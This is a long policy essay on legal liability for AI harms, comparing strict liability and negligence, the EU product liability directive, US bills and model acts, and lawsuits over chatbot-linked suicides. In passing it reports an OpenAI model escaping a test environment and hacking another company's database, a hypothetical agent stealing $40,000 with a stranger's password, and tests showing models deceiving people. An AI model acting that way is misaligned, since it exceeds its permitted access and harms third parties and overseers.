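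Finally, liability protects people who have no contract with the developer. Developers already have some reason to keep customers safe, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor. The stranger whose bank account the bookkeeping agent emptied had no such influence because they were not a customer.

Negligence also works without agreement in advance and protects strangers, but strict liability gives developers a reason to take more care than a court would require. Weil accepts that both kinds of liability have limits. No court would hold a developer responsible for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up, even if one of them then rushed out a dangerous model. For catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, he would rely on punitive damages after smaller accidents.

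### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities they regard as abnormally dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* cites blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful. Weil adds the example of a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand. The activity must also be uncommon. Strict liability covers only harm that comes from the danger itself, so a visitor who tripped over the tiger's water bowl would have to prove negligence.

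A judge decides whether an activity qualifies for strict liability, as Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview from 2024. If one company trained a model, another fine-tuned it and a third deployed it, the judge would have to consider each step separately. Strict liability would apply to the steps that qualified and negligence to the rest. In many states, the victim could collect the full damages from any one of the liable companies, which could sue the others for their shares.

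Frontier development fits part of this description, since few companies do it and none can guarantee that its models are safe. But Ramakrishnan expects courts to resist extending strict liability to it. They have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to companies that sell them. In a 1985 case against a gunmaker, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must come from the activity itself and not from someone's misuse of the product. A model that helps a terrorist resembles the gun, but one that attacks a company's computers without being instructed to is more like the tiger, because the danger comes from the model itself.

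Another obstacle is that the activity must be uncommon. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, once treated common use as one of six factors. Under its third edition, an activity in common use can't qualify. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would weaken Weil's case over time. Whether the activity is common may depend on how the judge defines it, because millions of people use AI models but very few companies train the most powerful ones. Judges are also reluctant to extend the doctrine to new activities, and *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls the doctrine moribund.

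A legislature could impose strict liability without waiting for judges to do so. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause. The campaign group says the law has always treated this kind of risk as abnormally dangerous, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the gun case.

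Basing liability on the size of the harm avoids one of Ramakrishnan's objections, that nobody can say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help probably is, but it is less clear how a court should classify the ability to find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. However, the Institute's approach applies strict liability to the harms a developer is least able to pay for.

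### Where negligence may do better

Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt in any disaster gains little from making one less likely, but under negligence it can escape liability by taking enough care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of harm if the developer takes no precautions. The table shows the cost of each set of precautions plus the developer's expected losses in court, assuming that a court applying negligence would clear any developer that had taken the required precautions.

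| Precautions | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require advanced precautions | Under negligence, if courts require comprehensive ones | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m | $1,050m |
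| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses basic precautions. Negligence can lead it to choose advanced ones, but only if courts require no more than that. If courts required the comprehensive precautions that are best for society, the developer would be better off taking basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive options, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak to make it choose comprehensive precautions.

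His other main objection to strict liability is that developers would have to pay for all the harm their models do, although they can't charge for all the good. Suppose, in the first example, releasing the model six months early would also bring other people $15 million of benefits, perhaps because doctors could diagnose some diseases sooner. The release would then do $25 million of good and $20 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would still wait, because it would earn only $10 million.

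Strict liability could also lead developers to limit the information their models provide. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's information about a medicine to harm himself, it might train the model to provide very little about safe and unsafe doses, even to people with good reasons to ask. It might also have to pay if a beginner learned to program from its model and then used that skill to break into a digital wallet.

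Weil and Shavell would answer this objection with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's reasons for making its model refuse a particular question, and that a subsidy for each useful answer would be almost impossible to administer. He seems right, but a narrower form of strict liability would avoid most of the problem. Rhode Island's SB 358, for example, would not have made the developer strictly liable for the misused medicine or the digital wallet, because the user intended the harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drafted rule for plain malfunctions would largely avoid this objection.

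### Harm without a sale

Product liability usually applies only if a company sells or commercially distributes a defective product. Ramakrishnan describes several ways in which a careless developer could cause harm without doing either:

- An employee steals the weights of a dangerous model because the developer stored them badly.
- A foreign government intercepts the weights on their way to official testers.
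- The developer publishes the weights for no commercial reason, after too little testing.
- The developer gives a copy to an outside tester without discovering that a criminal works there.
- A model that the developer uses only inside the company causes harm outside it.

In July 2026, during internal use, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

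Negligence can cover all of these cases because it concerns the developer's conduct, whether or not the developer sold anything. In 2008 Florida's supreme court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against thieves who might use it to kill, which is a useful precedent for cases involving stolen model weights. Strict liability could cover the same cases if judges accepted that training a frontier model was abnormally dangerous, but until they do, negligence is the only tort that clearly covers them all.

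### Two proposed extensions

Negligence has gaps too, because it seldom compensates people for purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a wider duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. The bookkeeping agent used a stranger's password to take $40,000, so its conduct would probably qualify. The stranger would still have to prove that the developer had been careless, which the Rhode Island bills would not require.

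Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss would go too far. For example, it might let users who had become deeply attached to GPT-4o sue OpenAI for withdrawing it. To support his narrower duty, he cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded a third party, although the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. A developer may have no comparable warning about a new model, although Ramakrishnan argues that tests have already shown frontier models deceiving people.

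His second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. Victims may need expert witnesses, but many independent evaluators used to work for the developers and still depend on them for access to models. Courts already let a jury infer negligence from some accidents, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Ramakrishnan would apply a similar rule, which he calls a malfunction doctrine, when a model behaves in a plainly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could then find for the victim without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

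These changes would not solve the problem of causation. If the developer's mistake was to skip a test, the stranger must show that the test would have revealed that the model used other people's passwords, and that the developer would then have prevented the theft. Weil considers this a reason for strict liability, since nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. But a victim deciding whether to sue can't be sure that the court will relax the requirement.

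The malfunction doctrine might also mean that the public learns less from lawsuits about what went wrong, because victims who can win without evidence of carelessness have less reason to search a developer's records. Ramakrishnan expects many victims to search anyway, because proof of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages.

### A test that could end up in court

Punitive damages also give developers a reason not to create records of their models' dangers. If a test shows that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it after only partly reducing the risk, victims can use the results to show that the model could cause their injury and that the developer knew. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive especially serious for AI because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do. In his summary for The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse"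 in some important respects. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He changed his mind as highly dangerous capabilities began to emerge, and now wants regulation before harm occurs, with liability as a backstop.

His evidence comes mainly from other industries, such as chemicals, and he doesn't measure how AI companies respond to lawsuits. Some AI companies do publish damaging results. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Tests can also help a developer in court, and OpenAI relied on its testing when a family sued it over their teenager's suicide.

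To see when the incentive would matter, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden fault. A faulty model has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of harm. A test that would find the fault costs $200,000, and a repair that would halve the risk of harm costs $1 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, would lower the total expected cost to society from $2 million to $1.4 million.

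Now suppose that victims would win 30 per cent of the time if the developer hadn't tested, but 80 per cent of the time if they could use the test results. Expected damages are $600,000 without the test and $800,000 with it. The test and possible repair add $400,000, bringing the total with testing to $1.2 million, so the developer expects to save $600,000 by not testing. The table compares several ways of changing the developer's decision.

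| Law | Developer's expected cost if it tests | If it doesn't | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.2m | $0.6m | No |
| Negligence, but victims can't use the results | $0.7m | $0.6m | No |
| Strict liability, causation easy to prove | $1.4m | $2m | Yes |
| Strict liability, causation hard to prove without the results | $1.2m | $0.6m | No |
| Negligence, with triple damages for not testing | $1.2m | $1.8m | Yes |
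| Mandatory testing | $1.2m | Not allowed | Yes |

A legislature could keep test results out of court, as many American states do with hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. In the example, this protection nearly changes the developer's decision, but a developer has little reason to look for faults if victims rarely win. The protection could also deprive victims of their best evidence. It would be more useful for results that developers report to a regulator, because the regulator could act on them.

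Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, so it solves the problem for victims who need the results only for that, but not for those who also need them to prove causation. Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability could even encourage a developer to publish a model's weights instead of selling access, because no company records how people use downloaded copies. Under negligence, choosing the riskier form of release could at least count as carelessness.

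Under a negligence rule, courts could encourage testing by treating a failure to test as careless. The developer in the example would test if it would otherwise lose more than 60 per cent of victims' cases. The malfunction doctrine would improve victims' chances, but only where they could also prove causation.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages against developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that don't employ independent evaluators. Tripling the damages is enough in the example. Higher damages would have little effect on a company that already expected to go bankrupt, so he also suggests making directors personally liable after some catastrophes.

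Mandatory testing works most directly because it removes the developer's choice of whether to test. Liability then gives the developer a reason to act on what it finds. In the example, once the test reveals the fault, a repair costing $1 million lowers expected damages from $8 million to $4 million. But a developer that fears the results may choose an easy test or run a hard one badly, so Ramakrishnan wants officials or independent experts to have the power to check its work. Under EU law, developers may carry out the required evaluations themselves.

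## Product liability for AI in statutes and in the first lawsuits

Families who have sued AI companies over deaths have usually claimed both negligence, which concerns the developer's conduct, and product liability, which concerns the product it sold. Legislators in Europe and America have drafted rules that would make product liability claims easier to win.

### Three kinds of defect and two tests

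A product can have a manufacturing, design or warning defect. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable no matter how good its quality control was. A design defect makes every bottle equally dangerous. A product has a warning defect if its warnings don't cover foreseeable dangers and explain how to avoid them.

American courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in ordinary or foreseeable use. A parked car that bursts into flames fails this test, and a jury can decide that without expert testimony. The risk-utility test weighs the danger of a design against its benefits, and usually asks whether the maker could have chosen a safer alternative. Suppose a saw without a guard causes injuries that cost $30 on average over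 its life, and a $12 guard would reduce this to $10. The guard prevents $20 of harm for $12, so the saw is defective without it. If the guard cost $25, it would cost more than the harm it prevented.

In many states the victim has to propose a safer design, usually with an expert's help. The law favors victims more in California, where several families have sued OpenAI. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim can use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In 1994 California's supreme court restricted the consumer expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors may know how safe a chatbot should be for a child, but they probably have no settled expectations about the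 safety of an agent with access to a bank account.

### Why AI models fit the tests badly

A company can argue that software isn't a product. The *Restatement* mainly defines products as tangible goods, whereas developers often provide AI over the internet as a service. Courts also rarely apply product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which are closer to technical tools. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, while the agent that emptied a stranger's bank account seems more like a tool.

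Manufacturing defects are hard to identify because every copy of a model's weights is the same. A victim could argue that the model departed from its developer's intentions, for example by using a password when the developer's published rules forbade it. If courts accepted this argument, developers would be liable for most misbehaviour even if no one proposed a safer design. The developer would answer that the model was exactly what its training had produced.

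Design defects are difficult to prove for other reasons. Consumers have no single expectation of a model that writes poems, checks tax returns and operates other software. A victim who proposes a safer design might have to show that a model with different training would have behaved better in the same conversation. Only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to test this, and a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often may also make it refuse useful ones. It is much easier to propose a change to the product around the model, such as requiring a person to confirm each payment.

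Warnings do little for bystanders, who never see them. Courts generally judge a product as it was when it left the maker's control, but developers keep changing their models after release. By the time of a trial, the version that caused the harm may no longer be in use.

### The EU's new directive and the one it withdrew

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, resolves the first of these difficulties by making software a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. This includes AI systems, according to the recitals. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones, so courts have yet to apply the new rules.

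The directive has one test for all defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to learn after release. A claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
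2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
3. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.
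4. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Safety regulation could help victims win lawsuits, because breaching it can establish a presumption that the product was defective. Courts would have to decide whether the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models count as safety requirements of this kind.

The directive also extends responsibility beyond the date of sale. A company can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the bookkeeping company learned of a new way to hijack its agent and left the agent unprotected, it could be liable for any resulting injury.

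It would still owe the stranger nothing for the $40,000, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Companies also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. Developers often can't explain why frontier models behave as they do, so this defence could be a serious gap in a rule that lawyers describe as strict.

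The Commission had proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault, including some that the product rules don't reach, such as discrimination. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances it would also have required them to presume that a defendant's failure to take care had caused the AI system's output, but victims would still have had to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. Victims of discrimination or purely financial loss in Europe still depend mainly on national law and its rules of proof.

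### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from any AI system, with no computing threshold. Durbin said the bill would force companies to develop their products "with safety in mind" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

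Drug & Device Law (2025), a legal blog, lists four grounds for a claim under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It notes that manufacturing defects are not a separate ground. The bill partly makes up for this by counting "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could hardly argue that surprising behaviour was not part of the design.

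A victim who alleged a design defect would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which is similar to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. It is unclear whether victims who relied on strict liability would need to propose an alternative, because the rule refers to the clause on negligent design but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the clause on strict liability.

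The AI LEAD Act covers financial injury, so the stranger could claim the $40,000. The bookkeeping company would count as a developer because it designed the agent. If it had bought a finished agent and used it as intended, it could leave the lawsuit as long as the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent, the bookkeeping company might have to pay in the developer's place. This would protect victims but make small businesses bear the risk that a supplier goes bankrupt.

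Under the bill, a product that violated a safety regulation would be defective with respect to the risks the regulation addressed. Compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour, so the bill contains no safe harbour. States would remain free to pass stronger protections. The bill refers to harm to business, but its section on who may sue lists only individuals and attorneys general. Congress has not enacted the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

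### A model act and a House draft

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a template that has no force unless a state enacts it. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It defines a frontier model by its abilities, so it could cover a developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

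Courts would keep their state's existing tests for defects but also have to consider a list of safety practices. The list includes whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer protected its weights, and whether testing before release was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Much of the list could come from a pre-deployment statute, but no official would check these practices before release, and a court would do so only if somebody was harmed.

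The model act would require developers to keep test results and other records for six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could infer that the missing records would have counted against it. This would reduce the advantage of not testing, but because the inference is optional, developers would have to guess how often judges would draw it.

The Future of Life Institute would also give developers little protection when somebody alters a model. The developer would have to prove that the change was substantial, unforeseeable and the cause of the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not qualify, nor would a change that the developer should have known it was enabling by releasing the model. A developer that publishes weights knows that strangers can remove the safeguards, so it could rarely use this exception. The Rhode Island bill of 2025 was much more lenient because it would have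 spared the developer strict liability when the stranger intended the harm.

Any company whose conduct contributed to the harm could have to pay the victim in full and then seek contributions from the others. Developers could not use contracts to make deployers cover the developers' share. This restriction would protect startups with little bargaining power, but a developer that can't pass on its legal costs might refuse to supply risky fields, as DuPont did with implants.

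On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). The draft is open for comments and is not yet a bill before the House. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it covers harm by developers' AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue. It is therefore narrower than the Senate bill and closer in subject to the Rhode Island bills. The Democrats, Trahan's party, take control of Congress in January 2027, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists company liability among their plans.

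| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Model act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Senate bill, not enacted | Template for states |
| Products covered | Software generally, except non-commercial open-source software | Any AI system | Frontier models |
| Purely financial loss | No | Yes | Depends on state law |
| Test for a defect | Safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires | Safer alternative design, with exceptions | State's existing tests, plus listed safety practices |
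| Help with proof | Disclosure orders and presumptions | Inference from the kind of accident | Inference from missing records |
| Changes after release | Developer answers for its updates and for missing safety updates | Court judges the product as sold or distributed | Court considers monitoring, updates and new tests |
| Deployer's liability | If it substantially modifies the product | If it modifies or misuses the product, or the developer can't pay | If its conduct contributed to the harm |

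### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human and kept children talking to them without adequate protection. The company argued that the app was not a product and that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbots' words.

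In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. On this reasoning, a lack of age checks could be a defect, but a character's opinion could not. This resembles the distinction between the aeronautical chart and the mushroom encyclopedia, but it is harder to draw for a chatbot because its design largely determines what it says.

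The judge decided only that Garcia could win if she proved her allegations, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In January 2026, about 22 months after the death, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as had several other families, without disclosing the terms. No court had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Even without a judgment against it, the company had by then stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

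### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged and instructed their son in self-harm. The *First Amended Complaint* contains strict product liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. It also contains claims for unfair business practices and wrongful death, and a survival action, which a person's estate brings for harm suffered before death.

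The family's argument shows how a claimant can propose a safer design that doesn't require retraining the model. The parents alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the safer design was infeasible. It could still dispute that the change would have prevented the death, or argue that ending a conversation might leave some users worse off.

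In its court response, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (ThePrint). After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenagers may be in distress. The prospect of liability may have hastened these changes, but the publicity may have too, and OpenAI had published plans for better safeguards on the day the parents sued. The case does not appear to have reached trial by early December 2026, some 20 months after the death.

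Other families have used similar theories. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes how the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, alleged in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. Kristie Carrier's *Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, has the same seven grounds as the Raines' claim. In July 2026, Elizabeth Mall sued in a federal court in Florida, alleging in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that ChatGPT had assisted and encouraged a violent crime. OpenAI may be able to argue in her case that the criminal's own decision, not the product, caused the harm.

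The main ruling of 2026 was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, while hers sued in a California state court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not continue alongside the state one, but on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because the state case would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

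The best example of a jury verdict on the design of an AI product comes from cars. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one-third responsible for the crash because of its defective design and failure to warn. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla challenged the verdict.

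| Case | Harm | Result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | April 2019 | Jury verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 | About 22 months |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | Apparently no trial by December 2026 | 20 months so far |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | August 2025 | Judge lets the case continue, April 2026 | 8 months |

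Frontier developers replace their models much faster than this. A verdict six years after an accident would concern a product several generations old, although the principle behind it could still apply to newer ones.

Lawsuits can also lead to rules that apply before a model is released. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a court agreed, its order would be much like a licence condition, except that a judge would set the terms instead of an agency. The AI LEAD Act would also allow courts to issue orders, in addition to awarding damages.

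### When the defendant goes bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It listed more than 200 creditors and other interested parties.

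Under American bankruptcy law, a company's filing automatically stops most lawsuits against it. People with injury claims generally become unsecured creditors. Lenders with collateral are paid from that collateral first, and the costs of the bankruptcy are also paid before unsecured claims. Unsecured creditors then share what is left in proportion to their claims. A family that received its settlement well before the filing will usually keep the money, but one that is still owed money has to join the other unsecured creditors.

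Disney offered $20 million for Character.AI's assets at the start of the case (Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*). In early December the company announced that another buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If $20 million of this remained for unsecured creditors with $200 million in claims, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000.

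The company said the service would keep running under its new owner. Bankruptcy courts can often let a buyer take a business free of earlier claims, in which case the victims could claim against the sale proceeds but not against the business still earning money from the product. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Their notice reserved the right to object but imposed no conditions on a buyer.

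When a developer goes bankrupt, a victim may still recover from a supplier or business partner that shares responsibility, because a bankruptcy filing doesn't automatically stop claims against other companies. The model act's joint liability would make this easier. In Garcia's case, the judge had let claims against Google proceed, and Google joined the settlement. The AI LEAD Act's rule that a deployer pays for an insolvent developer would not have helped Character.AI's users, because the same company developed and deployed the product.

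### Whether AI needs its own liability law

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues that special liability rules for AI are a mistake because the law should address the harm, not the tool. A job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. In his view, extra liability for using AI would discourage employers, lenders and hospitals from adopting systems that might be less biased than their staff and that they could test and correct more easily. Like Perault, he worries about the cost to startups, and he extends that concern to charities.

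Lyons prefers laws like Utah's, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and prevents them from blaming the AI when they break consumer protection law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks take a similar view of developers' liability. They have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

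Lyons's main targets are Colorado's AI Act and New York City's rules on hiring software, which put duties on businesses that use AI. The product liability proposals mostly put the cost on developers, so they are less likely to deter employers from using AI directly, though developers may raise prices. His principle of equal treatment is still a useful test of these proposals. The EU directive largely meets it, because its rules apply to products of every kind. The AI LEAD Act does less well, because it would let people recover purely financial losses from a faulty AI system that they generally could not recover from the maker of a faulty cash register. It also defines AI so broadly that it might cover the spreadsheet in Lyons's example.

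Supporters of new legislation reply that general law leaves too much undecided. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law would work well in some respects but could penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. Courts can rule only on the cases before them, so they may be slow to fill the gaps. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, who says it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

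The lawsuits give each side some support. Garcia's claims survived under ordinary tort law, without an AI statute, as Lyons would expect. But only one trial judge ruled that a chatbot app can be a product, and the case settled before any higher court reviewed that ruling. Lyons also gives no measurements of how far liability reduces the use of AI. The implant suppliers' withdrawal supports his worry somewhat, but legal uncertainty can also deter companies.

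A legislature could reduce the uncertainty without singling AI out for heavier penalties. It could define all commercial software as a product and specify who must prove a defect and with what evidence. This would answer most of Lyons's objection about unequal treatment, but not his concern about cost, since clearer rules would probably help more victims win.

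## Harms too large for a company to pay

A frontier model could do far more harm than its developer could pay for. Character Technologies went bankrupt in 2026 without causing any catastrophe, and a large enough accident could bankrupt almost any company. Victims would then go largely unpaid, and the developer would have had too little reason to prevent the accident. The main proposed remedies are compulsory insurance and very large punitive damages after smaller accidents.

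### Why companies ignore part of the risk

Ability to pay is one of the four factors Shavell used to compare liability with regulation, and his paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines it more closely. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. He therefore takes too little care, and he may also take up an activity that he should leave alone. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

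Such people also have little reason to insure themselves. Suppose the man with $30,000 runs a business that has a 10 per cent chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm. Full insurance at a fair price would cost him $10,000 a year, but without insurance he expects to lose only $3,000. The other $7,000 of the premium would cover losses that his victims would otherwise bear. If the business earns him $5,000 a year, he will run it uninsured, although its expected harm is $10,000 a year.

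If the law required the business owner to buy insurance, he would rightly close the business, because the premium would be more than he earns. Suppose instead that the business earned enough to cover the premium, and that he could halve the risk by taking a precaution. Whether he took it would depend on whether the insurer could see what he was doing and adjust the premium.

| Situation | What the precaution saves him | Takes it if it costs $1,000? | If it costs $2,000? |
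|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1,500 | Yes | No |
| Full insurance, insurer checks his precautions | $5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | Nothing | No | No |

The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so he should take it at either price. Compulsory insurance leads him to take it if the insurer checks whether he has, but otherwise makes him more careless than he was when uninsured.

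Shavell considers other remedies too. A law could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start operating, but this would shut out some that could easily pay for the harm they do on average. If the minimum were $2 million, a chemical plant with fewer assets would be barred even if its expected losses were $100,000. Courts could make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which works if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. Safety regulation works whatever a company owns, but a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity.

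### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. Operators have to plug a well after using it, because an open well can leak methane and pollute groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state is left with an "orphan" well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay up to a fixed amount if the operator doesn't clean up. One bond could cover all of an operator's wells, and the Texas House Research Organization gives the amounts as $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for more than ten but fewer than 100, and $250,000 for 100 or more. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set prices based on each operator's finances and safety record.

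Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction in Texas to measure its effects. Each company had to post its bond when it renewed its annual licence during the year beginning March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose a late one, and companies with different months were similar in size. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies that hadn't yet renewed. The table gives other results from Boomhower's online appendix.

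| Outcome | Before the requirement | After it |
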